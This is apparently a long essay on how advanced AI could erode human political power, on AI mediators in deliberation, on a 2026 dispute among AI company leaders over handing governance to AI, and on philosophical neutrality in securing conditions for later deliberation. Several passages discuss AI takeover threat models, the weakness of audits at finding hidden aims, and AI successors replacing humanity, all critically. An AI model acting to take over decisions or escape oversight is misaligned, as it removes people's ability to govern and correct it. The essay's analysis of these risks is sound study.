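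Competition pushes companies to replace people with AI. A company that insists on careful human oversight will lose to one that lets AI decide faster. Developers can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power it uses, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers pay taxes on wages and must follow safety rules for staff, but face few equivalent costs for AI. Once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which makes replacing workers with AI even more attractive.

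A state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to represent its citizens, as Ball argues. It might use AI to influence what they believe, which would make it harder for them to organise. Citizens could try to use the state to protect their incomes, but companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

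Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps through shares or a state income, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In a worse one, people struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably. They argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, since the designers face the same competitive pressures as everyone else. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

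### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Oil states are the closest available test. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so, compares a state that lives on AI revenue with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn much of their income from oil. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a great deal on their citizens. But both are monarchies in which citizens have little power to remove their rulers, so a state that does not depend on its citizens for income can be generous without being accountable. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

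The Norwegian case suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Britain gave nearly all its men the vote in 1918, after four years of war fought by mass armies. They kept it when conscription ended in 1960. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, yet governments treat them fairly well, partly because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners are a minority in a country that still depends on its workers, many of whom expect to retire on the same terms. No democracy has yet had almost its whole population in the pensioners' position.

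Other critics question how much political influence ordinary people have now. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens' views had almost no effect on policy after accounting for what the affluent and organised interest groups wanted. If that is right, ordinary people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues assume. But it could also mean that governments look after citizens mainly because they need them, in which case it would be more dangerous if governments stopped needing them. The result is hard to interpret, because average and affluent Americans often want the same things.

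The most thorough objection is sociological. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this treat technology as the main actor in history. In these accounts, feedback makes the problem worse but never slows it down, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people actually interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

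Kulveit and colleagues say it is not guaranteed that people would notice and coordinate, because pressure in one part of society weakens the defences in another. Jedlička is right that they give conflict too small a role. But opposition needs leverage, which strikers would mostly have lost. Much of the evidence on surveillance also suggests that authorities can make protest harder. His objection is strongest for the coming years, while people still have economic power and may use it because they expect to lose it. The 2026 appeals to pace AI development are an early example.

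He also points out that expectations can be self-fulfilling. A sound bank fails if enough depositors believe it will. Likewise, if everyone at the AI companies thinks that people will inevitably lose control, nobody will try hard to prevent it.

Finally, people who lose influence may be able to regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. A country that relied on AI to run its hospitals and courts could still recover if enough people understood those institutions and could switch the AI off. A practical aim as AI takes over more work is therefore to keep alternatives available at every stage. But keeping human experts who aren't needed from day to day costs money, and competition discourages this spending.

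### Experiments with AI mediators

AI might also improve collective choice. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the best-known experiment. With more than 5,000 participants in Britain, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested a system named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Participants worked in groups of about five. Each wrote a private opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predicted rankings, much as in an election, to choose one. Members then criticised the chosen statement in writing, and the system revised it.

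The participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Outside judges also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and fairer. By the end, agreement among members had risen by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements gave the minority's criticisms more weight than the minority's share of the group. Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise as a virtual citizens' assembly, with a sample chosen to resemble the British population, and got similar results.

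These results are encouraging, but the experiment left out much of what makes collective choice difficult. Participants never spoke to each other, and nothing depended on the outcome. The system did not check whether opinions were based on true claims. Nobody tried to manipulate it, and its operators had no stake in the answers. The experiment also measured agreement, which is a doubtful measure of success on questions where groups can agree too soon. Five people may accept a statement because it is wiser than their earlier views, or only because it is too vague for anyone to object to.

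AI has already helped a real community deliberate on a large scale. In early 2025 Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green, asked residents for ideas for its 25-year plan. Nearly 8,000 people took part on an online platform where they could propose ideas anonymously and vote on other people's. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted the results far faster than a human team could have and found more than 2,000 ideas that at least 80% of voters supported. But participants were self-selected, there was no comparison group, and officials remained free to ignore the results. A list of ideas with 80% support also leaves out divisive issues, which are the ones a community most needs a way to decide.

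People may not want to take part in deliberation run by AI. In 2025 Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch reported a survey experiment in which 1,850 Germans read descriptions of the same deliberative tasks with either a human or an AI in charge. They were less willing to join when an AI was in charge, and expected the discussion to be worse. Those with more favourable views of AI minded less. An assembly that used AI might therefore attract mostly people who like AI, and its decisions would seem less legitimate to everyone else. The experiment measured expectations, so it doesn't show whether people would still object after trying such a system.

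None of this work tested a binding decision, a powerful participant who wanted a particular result, or a question that would reduce the participants' own power. Mediators like the Habermas Machine may bring opponents together better than the one-to-one AI conversations that Hewitt and colleagues tested, because group members respond to each other's opinions, though only through the machine.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

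In all of these experiments, people kept the final decision. In November 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about whether people should keep it.

Ball had raised the issue the previous month in a Harvard lecture, which he later published as an essay, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*. He asks readers to imagine a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest money better than humans can, even humans who use AI. If people only slow the company down, its owners have a powerful incentive to stop taking part. If this happened across the economy, humans would no longer control commerce. Ball calls the expectation that this will happen the silent consensus. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026), he told his audience that people in the industry expect it because they think it is inevitable, whether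 or not they think it is good.

In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes meeting this attitude in San Francisco, where an employee of a large AI company told her that he would prefer a different outcome but saw no alternative to rule by a benevolent AI once superintelligence existed. She found few concrete accounts of what such a handover would involve. One supporter, the blogger Scott Alexander, would let an AI choose humanity's direction if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and the poor record of audits at detecting well-hidden aims supports her doubt.

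Altman said that month that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" is a terrible sales pitch, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. On 22 November Wang wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. He thought a future in which everyone has more agency was possible, but would probably require the whole industry to leave its default path, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

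Three days later, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give superintelligent systems some of its decision-making power. Her sources were anonymous. She also cited an old company slide that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and several of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he had said society would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In a 2024 essay he mentioned, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

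Amodei rejected the report the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reproduced. He called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will absurd, and said that handing governance to AI was a terrible idea. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted the claim, but thought that even if it were true, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He said the same argument applied "word for word" to government by AI.

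He saw automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, as a separate question, and his views on it were mixed. Such automation could save many lives, but he thought society might want to limit AI's role in building more powerful AI, and might slow some uses to give workers time to adapt. He accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

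The Axios report is weak evidence about what Anthropic's staff believe, since it relied on unnamed people in a competitive industry. Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. Most of the earlier remarks were about tasks, not government, but the passage on distributing resources is closer to government than Amodei's distinction between the two allows.

That distinction is the most important issue in the dispute, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument makes it harder to maintain. Each decision by an office to hand a task to AI may be sensible, but after enough of them, elected officials may be choosing among options that AI systems devised, using forecasts they can't check, and leaving AI systems to carry out the result. They would still govern in a formal sense. Amodei's position needs some way to tell when automating tasks has become government by AI, and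 neither he nor his rivals have offered one.

Critics extended this complaint to everyone involved. The statistician Will Fithian observed that Wang had called for a different path but had neither described it nor said that Meta would slow down. Fithian wanted companies to immediately stop training new frontier models while governments negotiated an agreement with China. Mowshowitz wrote that most AI companies know people do not want a handover, have no better solution, and speak about democracy in the hope that someone will work out the details later. The only alternative he knew of that was less bad than a handover was not building superintelligence.

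Boaz Barak of OpenAI proposed using aligned AI systems to monitor the others and keep misaligned ones below the level at which they could endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, this would require limiting the speed of progress, and Barak did not know a good way to do that. Choosing not to build superintelligence is similarly difficult because nobody can yet enforce a halt across the industry.

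The newsletter Obsolete argued that a truly democratic process would begin by asking whether to build the technology at all. It noted that Anthropic had invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, but that the company alone decided what to do with their suggestions. In a September interview with CBS, Amodei had gone further, suggesting some form of joint oversight by a group of elected governments. He said this would take years, though he has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year.

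## Whether any condition can be neutral between views of the good

Amodei's suggestion that elected governments should jointly oversee AI will appeal to people who already believe in elections. Someone who thinks a priesthood or a wise king should rule could object that Amodei has settled part of a question that was meant to be left to later people. The same complaint applies to every enabling condition. Advocates of deferral want people alive now to avoid imposing their values on the future, but freedom to disagree and limits on power are values too, and many people reject them.

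The best defence would be to show that some conditions are neutral between rival views of the good, meaning ideas of what makes a life or a society go well. Philosophers have argued about such neutrality since the 1970s, mostly as a limit on what a state may do to its citizens.

### Two kinds of neutrality

In 1961 the US Supreme Court ruled on a Pennsylvania law that banned shops from selling clothes, furniture and some other goods on Sundays. Abraham Braunfeld and several other Orthodox Jewish shopkeepers in Philadelphia already closed on Saturdays for the Sabbath, so the law made them lose a second day of business each week. The Court still upheld the law because the state could defend a shared day of rest without claiming that Christianity was true.

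The Sunday law was neutral in its justification, because its supporters could defend it without assuming that any one view of the good is correct, but it was not neutral in its effect, because it made life harder for people with some views than for others.

Hardly any rule is neutral in its effects. The political theorist Alan Patten points out in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) that even laws protecting basic freedoms leave dull and unpopular ways of life worse off than they would be under a system that locked people into them. Setting no rules for AI would also have unequal effects, because the views whose supporters compete best would spread at the expense of the rest.

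Neutrality of justification has the opposite weakness of being too easy to achieve. Patten imagines legislators who make the majority's religion official only because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. Their reasons are neutral because they don't judge whether the religion is true, but members of other religions would hardly call the policy neutral.

He proposes a third standard, neutrality of treatment, which requires a government to accommodate rival views equally, even if some then do better than others. If a council lets any team book a public field, softball players and cricketers get equal treatment, even if the town has too few cricketers for a match. The Sunday law arguably fails this standard, since it protected one religion's day of rest and not another's.

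People who want to secure enabling conditions therefore need justifications that don't depend on one view of the good, and they need to consider how the conditions treat those who lose by them. Several philosophers claim to have found such justifications, starting from what people want, how people argue, or the fact that people hold beliefs.

### Means to almost any end

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they knew neither their own position in it nor their own view of the good. They could not choose principles to suit their own aims, but they would know that some things, such as liberties, opportunities, income and self-respect, are useful for almost any aim. Rawls called these primary goods. People could agree on principles for distributing them without first agreeing on what life is for.

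MacAskill applies the same reasoning to whole societies in his Forethought essay on viatopia. He uses the term "societal primary goods" for things like abundance, technology and the ability to avoid war. But he lists open options, reflection on values and well-designed debate separately. So even if his argument succeeds, it gives a neutral justification for the resources a society might use in deliberating, but not for most of what deliberation itself needs.

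The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's set-up seemed to presuppose "a liberal, individualistic conception" of the good. Money and a free choice of occupation are more useful to people who want to go their own way than to someone who thinks people can live well only in a certain kind of society, such as one united by a single faith. Rawls later accepted that his list of primary goods depends on thinking of citizens as free and equal. That is a moral idea, though he thought people with most of the views found in a democracy could share it.

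Rawls also had an answer for monks and others who want very little, which was that nobody has to use all the income or liberty they are entitled to. This is less convincing for societies, because a monk can give away his salary but can't opt out of living in a world with superintelligence. Some people also have reason to want less of what MacAskill lists. Someone who expects a civilisation spread across many galaxies to contain more misery than happiness would prefer that humanity never became capable of spreading.

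A good can also be useful to one group but useless once every group has it. Two rival empires may each want better weapons, but neither is safer if both get them. MacAskill includes coordination to avoid war, which helps with this, but people who want to win a war may not want it.

The argument still shows that a very wide range of people could use the goods on the list, though not that everyone could. It is weakest for people who think a good society must take one particular form.

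### Rules that people accept when they argue

Habermas and another German philosopher, Karl-Otto Apel, looked for rules that nobody could consistently reject, starting from what people do when they argue. Someone who argues for a claim is trying to convince others with reasons, which would make no sense if the others agreed only because of threats. So anyone who argues seriously has to suppose that everyone capable of speech may take part, that anyone may question any claim or make a new one, and that nobody may use force to prevent this. For example, we would not accept a committee's claim that it had become convinced a policy was fair by silencing everyone who disagreed.

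A sceptic who argues that these rules are mistaken offers reasons and expects other people to weigh them freely, so she relies on the rules while denying them. Apel and Habermas called this a performative contradiction, like saying aloud that one cannot speak. They concluded that nobody can argue against the rules without already accepting them, whatever their view of the good. With a further assumption about what it means to justify a norm, Habermas derived the principle that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the consequences of following it.

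A sceptic can refuse to argue. Apel answered that such a person offers no objection for anyone to meet. This is true, but a usurper with an army of loyal drones could take power without offering one. Habermas answered that nobody can give up reasoning with other people altogether and still live a sane life. But a ruler could meet that need by reasoning with his friends while silencing everyone else.

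A greater difficulty is that people need to follow the rules of argument only while they are arguing. A general may, without contradicting himself, welcome every objection from his staff in the morning because he wants a good plan, and expect them to obey him in the afternoon. Habermas made much the same point against philosophers who tried to derive political rights directly from the rules of discussion. He thought people would have to justify such rights separately, by discussing them with those affected. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use the argument to secure the conditions for discussion beforehand.

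The rules also don't settle who takes part. If everyone capable of speech may take part, the rules exclude chickens and newborn babies, and might admit a million copies of the same AI system.

### What believers have reason to want

Cheryl Misak and Robert Talisse, who both draw on the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce, start from something even harder to avoid than arguing, which is having beliefs. Their argument, in the version that Talisse (2010), in *Saving Pragmatist Democratic Theory (from Itself)*, gives, goes roughly as follows:

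1. To believe something is to take it to be true. Nobody can sincerely think "I believe it's raining, but it's not."
2. People cannot believe things at will. If Talisse asks someone to believe that he has exactly 27 dollars in his left pocket, she will find herself looking for a reason to think so.
3. Believers therefore see themselves as responding to reasons, which commits them to testing their beliefs against other people's reasons and experiences.
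4. They can do this properly only if they have free speech, open debate, protected dissent and access to the institutions that make decisions.
5. So anyone who holds beliefs has reason to support democracy, whatever they think makes a life good.

Talisse bases his argument for democracy on the norms of belief. He prefers this to the argument of an earlier pragmatist, John Dewey, who justified democracy by an ideal of human flourishing that reasonable people could reject. Talisse thinks nobody can reasonably reject the norms of belief, because anyone who rejected them for a reason would be following them.

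Some religious believers seem to be an exception. Matthew Festenstein described a fundamentalist who accepts a religious authority without relying on any reasons. Talisse replied that real fundamentalists nearly always think they have reasons, and are often eager to give them. This reply answers Festenstein better than it answers Michael Bacon. Bacon pointed out that some believers avoid debate with outsiders because they think it could lead people away from the truth, so they oppose open inquiry out of concern for truth.

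An invented example shows that this position can be consistent. A woman is 99% sure that her faith is true. She expects open debate to draw 10% of her community away from the faith if it is true, and 50% if it is false. On average, then, she expects debate to lead 9.9% of the community (0.99 × 10%) to lose a true belief and only 0.5% (0.01 × 50%) to escape a false one. She would favour debate only if her confidence fell below about 83%.

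Talisse could reply that a religious believer has no right to be 99% sure of something she refuses to test. But she may think revelation is much better evidence than debate. In 2014 Talisse accepted that people who agree on the norms of belief can still disagree about what counts as evidence.

*Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* tries to avoid this problem by starting from a weaker premise, that everyone has aims of some kind, whether or not they aim at truth. Other people's experience helps them choose and achieve their aims, so everyone has reason to value other people's input and to support the free exchange of ideas. People can still refuse to debate. The philosophers Eva Erman and Niklas Möller had imagined a brilliant chemist, Professor Winifred, who refuses to listen to the antifeminists who approach her on the way to her laboratory. On the weaker view, she can walk past them and still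 think they have a right to speak.

More people could accept this premise, but it gives them less reason to protect everyone's freedom. A ruler has reason to want candid advice, but he can get it privately from a few trusted people. He also has to weigh the benefits of public debate against the danger that it will drive him from power.

Even if the argument justifies open inquiry, it may not justify democracy. *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* illustrates this with King Philo of Peirceton, an admirer of Peirce. He gives his subjects freedom of speech, assembly and religion, discusses every decision with them at length and changes his mind when they give him good reasons. But they cannot vote, he makes every decision himself, and the norms of belief do not require him to step down.

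Erman and Möller, in *Why Democracy Cannot Be Grounded in Epistemic Principles* (2016), argue more generally that the norms of belief cannot justify democracy by themselves, because an equal voice in a discussion is different from an equal say in the decision. Talisse had acknowledged that believers might treat one another as mere consultants, and suggested that inquiry might need political force, but did not explain why.

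One could defend the vote on practical grounds instead. King Philo's subjects are free only while he and his successors want them to be, and the power to remove a king would help them protect that freedom. I think this is a better reason for elections than anything in the concept of belief, but it depends on evidence about how rulers behave. It would be less persuasive if AI systems could reliably hold a king to his promises.

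### Judges as referees

American lawyers have had a similar dispute about the Supreme Court, whose unelected judges can strike down laws. John Hart Ely wanted to explain how they could do this without imposing their own values. In *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (1978), and later in his book *Democracy and Distrust*, he argued that courts should leave the choice between values to elected representatives and intervene only when the political process breaks down. The process breaks down when those in power block the channels of political change to stay in office, or when a majority keeps favouring itself at the expense of a minority whose support it doesn't need. Ely compared judges to referees, who should step in when a team gains an unfair advantage, not because the wrong team has scored.

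He supported this with the history of the US Constitution, whose most conspicuous attempts to protect particular values had failed. Slavery ended only after a civil war, and the constitutional ban on alcohol adopted in 1919 lasted 14 years. Five of the eleven amendments adopted between 1913 and the time he was writing had extended the vote. This is some evidence that people with different values can live with rules about process for longer than with rules about outcomes, though it comes from only one country.

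Laurence Tribe, another constitutional scholar, replied in 1980 that choosing which channels matter already takes a moral stand. Judges can't protect everyone's right to vote without deciding whether "everyone" includes foreigners, prisoners or teenagers. Protecting minorities from prejudice requires even more moral judgment. Burglars are an unpopular minority, but people don't regard laws against burglary as a failure of representation. Many states then also punished gay sex, and a judge who thought those laws showed prejudice but burglary laws didn't would need a view about which conduct was wrong.

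Ely had considered a simpler form of this objection, that participation is itself a value. He answered that American judges could properly enforce this value because it supports representative democracy, the system they work in. This is reasonable in a dispute about the American constitution, but it will not persuade people who reject representative democracy. Some who accept it also criticise Ely. A law teacher reported in Balkinization's *John Hart Ely and Kids Today* (2020) that students disliked Ely's theory mainly because it assumed a fair political process, whereas they thought money tilts elections towards the wealthy.

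Tribe's objection would apply to any plan for open deliberation about the long-term future. The organisers would have to decide whether digital minds could take part, and whether each copy of a mind counted separately. They couldn't leave these questions to the participants, because the answers would determine who the participants were.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that states should not try to be neutral. He thought governments should help people live good lives, which means judging which lives are good. He also thought people should be free to shape their own lives, but that this freedom is valuable only when they use it to pursue something worthwhile. They therefore need worthwhile options, and many options depend on public support. For example, nobody can marry in a society without an institution of marriage.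 A neutral government might let such options disappear.

Someone could agree with Raz and still support enabling conditions, because a government may know that marriage is worth supporting without knowing what to do with a galaxy. Patten notes that people often choose to be neutral for reasons that are not neutral, as when a country stays out of a quarrel between two neighbours to keep the friendship of a third. Ignorance about the best future could be such a reason. It would not persuade people who are sure they know which future is best, and Raz's followers could say that we already know enough to rule out some futures, such as very cruel ones.

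There is probably no condition that every view of the good has to accept. But far more rival views could accept some conditions than others, each for its own reasons, and we can call a condition more neutral the more views could accept it. Religious toleration is a familiar example. A devout person may support it because she thinks forced faith is worthless, a sceptic because he doubts that anyone knows which religion is true, and a merchant because religious wars ruin trade. Rawls called this kind of agreement, in which people support the same thing for different reasons, an overlapping consensus.

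On this measure, a rule can be fairly neutral even if its most famous defence is not. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* describes the philosopher Charles Larmore's reading of Mill, in which Mill's principles were neutral between ways of life but his defence of them relied on the value of individuality, which many people dispute. Someone who does not value individuality can still support free speech because it helps people find their mistakes.

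The measure is easy to abuse. An ingenious person can find a reason for almost any view to accept almost anything, so only reasons that the view's holders already have, or would readily recognise as their own, should count. Counting views is also unreliable, because a philosopher can divide utilitarianism into dozens of versions that all favour the same rule. It is more informative to ask how much the supporting views differ and how many people hold opposing views.

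Vague rules also look more neutral than they are. Nearly everyone favours fair debate, but fewer people agree once someone has to decide who may speak and who pays for the venue. The test should therefore apply to a rule specific enough to enforce, even though fewer people will support it.

People who can't accept a rule may still be able to live with it if the burden on them is small. In the Sunday case, Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that most states with similar laws exempted people who kept a different day of rest. With such an exemption, Braunfeld could have opened on Sundays while most people still had their day off. Early rules about AI could make similar allowances, for example by letting communities that distrust AI advisers do without them.

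Some people will reject a condition because they want to stop others from pursuing their own view of the good. Patten argues that the state owes such views no neutrality, because it is contradictory to demand equal treatment in order to deny it to others. His argument works only against people who ask for equal treatment. Someone who openly says that the true faith should rule and that its rivals deserve nothing is consistent. Anyone who secures the condition against his wishes is taking a side, and will have to defend that choice by arguing that he is wrong.

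## Which conditions justify acting now

Anyone who takes a side by acting early can still choose how much to demand. Someone who thinks his faith should rule everyone, for example, will object less to a law that leaves him free to practise it than to one that closes his church. A ban on seizing power and a plan to make every country a democracy would both protect future generations from a dictator, but the plan would also settle how every nation governs itself.

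Four questions help to decide whether a particular version of a condition is worth securing now:

- Acceptance: could people with rival views of the good accept it for their own reasons?
- Timing: would it be too late to secure it once superhuman advice exists?
- Reversal: could later people undo it if they decided it was a mistake?
- Means: can people bring it about without giving someone the power it should prevent?

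A condition that does badly on timing can wait. One that does badly on acceptance may still be right, but its supporters should justify it to the people who lose out and exempt them where possible. Doing badly on means almost rules a condition out, because people would be creating the danger they were trying to avoid.

These questions are not neutral, since someone who is sure what humanity should do with the future has no reason to care whether later people can undo what is done today. The questions are useful to people who accept the argument for deferral and want to know what it allows them to do now.

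### Narrow and broad versions

Each condition has a narrow version, which secures only what later deliberation needs, and a broad version, which goes further. The answers below are rough judgements.

| Version | Acceptance: could rival views accept it? | Timing: would waiting be too late? | Reversal: could later people undo it? | Means: possible without creating the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
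| Narrow: ban on seizures of power | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Broad: democracy worldwide | No | Partly | Doubtful | No |
| Narrow: honest advisers | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Broad: advisers that teach certain values | No | No | Doubtful | No |
| Narrow: public access to advice | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Broad: public access to every capability | No | No | No | Partly |
| Narrow: protection of critics | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
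| Broad: unlimited speech | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow: some working means of collective choice | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Broad: present institutions as they stand | No | Partly | Doubtful | Partly |
| Narrow: a short delay | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Broad: a long pause | No | Yes | Doubtful | No |

The case for acting now is strongest for a ban on seizures of power. Both monarchies and democracies can accept one, since kings fear coups and democrats fear presidents who refuse to leave. Worldwide democracy is the hardest condition to bring about safely. A coalition strong enough to change every undemocratic government could also rule them all, and some of those governments have nuclear weapons.

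But a ban on all coups would protect dictators already in office. In April 1974 Portuguese army officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted more than forty years, and the country held free elections a year later. Such a ban would have forbidden this. Exempting coup leaders who promise elections would not help much, since most of them do. A better rule would forbid anyone to take or keep power by using AI in place of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation they would otherwise need. It would have allowed the Portuguese coup, because the officers needed thousands of people to cooperate. This rule would lose some support, though, since a dictator who plans to automate his police would no longer sign.

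Almost everyone wants their own AI adviser to be honest, but fewer people want everyone else's to be, and governments that depend on propaganda certainly don't. A rule requiring AI advisers to be honest is needed now, because people with a dishonest adviser may ask it whether they need a better one. Teaching people values can wait, and it is hard to reverse because the people who would have to undo it would have learned to approve of it.

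However, the line between the two versions is blurred. Even an adviser that only sets out the arguments on whether it is wrong to eat meat has to choose which ones are worth including. Some people also want advisers to do more. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* noted that MacAskill wants AI systems to encourage people to be good and help them reflect, and worried that AI might lack the moral sense this requires. Moorhouse replied that AI could in principle reason about morality as people do, though he thought the skill would be hard to train. A narrow rule can at least require developers to disclose the values they have trained into an adviser.

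Giving the public every capability, rather than only general advice, would better keep a small group from being the only people with the strongest hacking tools. But it would also give those tools to anyone who wants to use them. People can release a capability later, but nobody can recall published weights, so waiting makes sense.

Unlimited speech also has an advantage over the narrow version because it needs no censor. A rule that protects critics but not ten thousand fake accounts needs someone to tell them apart, and that person might call a real critic fake. Courts that the government doesn't control reduce this danger but don't remove it. However, unlimited speech is harder for people to accept because it would also protect blackmail and threats, which people with almost any view of the good have reason to punish.

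Nearly anyone could accept a requirement for "some working means of collective choice" because the phrase is vague. Fewer rulers would accept an enforceable version, which might require each country to keep a known procedure that ends in a decision and lets people change the procedure itself. Present institutions make decisions hard to reverse because those who win under them resist change, but they already exist, unlike any better design. A country that abolished its parliament just before superintelligence arrived, hoping to build something wiser, might end up with neither. The sensible course is to keep present institutions running while making them easier to change.

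A short delay is the hardest of the narrow versions to defend. Patients waiting for a cure have a good reason to reject it, and so does any government that expects its rival to cheat. In the same thread, one participant wanted to pause AI immediately, because many opportunities to improve the future come early in the transition and people aren't ready for them. Another replied that a pause in two years might do ten times as much good, because AI could help with the work by then.

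If that guess is right, waiting is better unless it cuts the chance of a pause to below a tenth of what it is today. Even a 20% risk that someone seizes power in the meantime would leave the later pause eight times as valuable as a pause now. But the guess assumes that AI will be a good guide to philosophy and strategy in two years. If AI is persuasive but not wise by then, a pause now could easily be worth more.

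People may find it easier to agree on a capability at which to stop than on a date. In a November post reproduced by NDTV Profit, Amodei wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. A company that believes this has its own reason to accept a rule against letting AI do so.

A delay of six months would be easy to accept and easy to end, but too short for most people to change their minds. A delay of many decades would need an enforcer powerful enough to be a danger itself. A delay of a few years that ends unless legislatures renew it is a compromise, though it may still be too short for the hardest decisions.

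### People who lose under the narrow versions

Autocrats lose out when critics are protected and when a ban on taking power also covers keeping it. An autocrat's wish to keep ruling gives other people no reason to let him. But some of his subjects may sincerely prefer a king or a single ruling party, and their view deserves to be heard along with the others. The narrow conditions would let them keep a king as long as their children could choose differently.

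Movements that are certain of their doctrine lose out when their young members can hear critics and question honest advisers. The philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of meta-utopia, which MacAskill mentions in a footnote to his Forethought essay on viatopia, could reduce this loss. In a meta-utopia, different communities pursue different visions of the good society, people may leave as they wish, and nobody may impose a vision on anyone else. A movement could then live by its doctrine but could not stop people from leaving, which is still a loss to someone who believes that those who leave are damned.

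This objection is a reason to demand as little of such movements as possible, but it doesn't justify giving them a veto. If two movements could each veto any rule that didn't put them in charge, there would be no rule, and the stronger movement would win. A movement that thinks it might be the weaker one therefore has a reason to accept the narrow conditions. A movement that expects to win has no such reason, and other people can only tell it that they don't accept its claim to rule them.

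Some people want AI successors to replace humanity. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse contrasted two views whose supporters all want to avoid obvious catastrophes but could disagree profoundly about what should come next. The view he called "humanity forever" holds that a great future has to carry on recognisably human values. The other holds that a great future must be radically different from the present, perhaps with different kinds of beings in charge. His example of the second view was Dan Faggella's idea of a "Worthy Successor".

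The narrow conditions would allow later people to choose successors after hearing honest advice. Faggella's side would lose time and the chance to go ahead without asking. The other side would also have to compromise, since it would probably prefer a permanent ban. In an interview that Mills reported, Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis, saying that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Moore and Amodei could both support leaving the final decision with people today, Moore for religious reasons and Amodei out of concern for self-determination. But if Moore is right, no later vote could give that dominion to machines.

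A human vote would disadvantage Faggella's side, since people are unlikely to vote for their own replacement. His supporters could compare it to letting stable owners decide whether to allow cars, and they have a point, because the beings who might benefit would have no vote. But acting without a vote would require knowing that the successors were worthy, and nobody can yet check an AI system's aims well enough to know that. If later people mistakenly refuse, their descendants can reconsider, whereas a mistaken agreement now may leave nobody to change course.

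### The right to bind later people

All of these rules would bind people who had no say in them. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson asked what right anyone has to do this. He started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning they may use it but don't own it outright. If a man could load his land with unlimited debts, he could spend its produce for generations to come, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the same was true of nations, so a generation's laws and debts should bind only for as long as it lasted.

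Jefferson worked out the 19-year limit from a table of deaths by the French naturalist Buffon. A society with 23,994 births a year would always have 348,417 people over 21, and half of those alive at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. By then, most of the adults who had agreed to a law would be gone, and he thought that anyone who still enforced it would be using force without right.

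Longer lives would undermine this rule. If the population were steady and everyone lived to 80, half of today's adults would be dead in about 30 years. If everyone lived to 1,000, half would be dead in about 490 years, and if people stopped dying, the term would never end. In an 1824 letter to John Cartwright, Jefferson repeated that a generation may bind itself for as long as its majority is alive. On that principle, the first people to live indefinitely could keep their laws in force for as long as they outnumbered everyone born after them. A fixed term of years would protect later people better than a term based on lifetimes.

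James Madison, then a member of Congress, replied in February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and that those who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. A nation might borrow to repel a conquest, for example, and its descendants would benefit from the victory. Madison's test was whether the burdens left to later generations exceeded the benefits.

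This is a helpful way to judge early rules about AI. Preventing a permanent dictatorship is much like repelling a conquest, so later people could reasonably bear some of the burden. A treaty that divided every star system among today's states would benefit the living and burden their successors. It would be more like an example in Jefferson's letter, in which French kings borrow so much from Genoa that the interest takes the whole rent of France.

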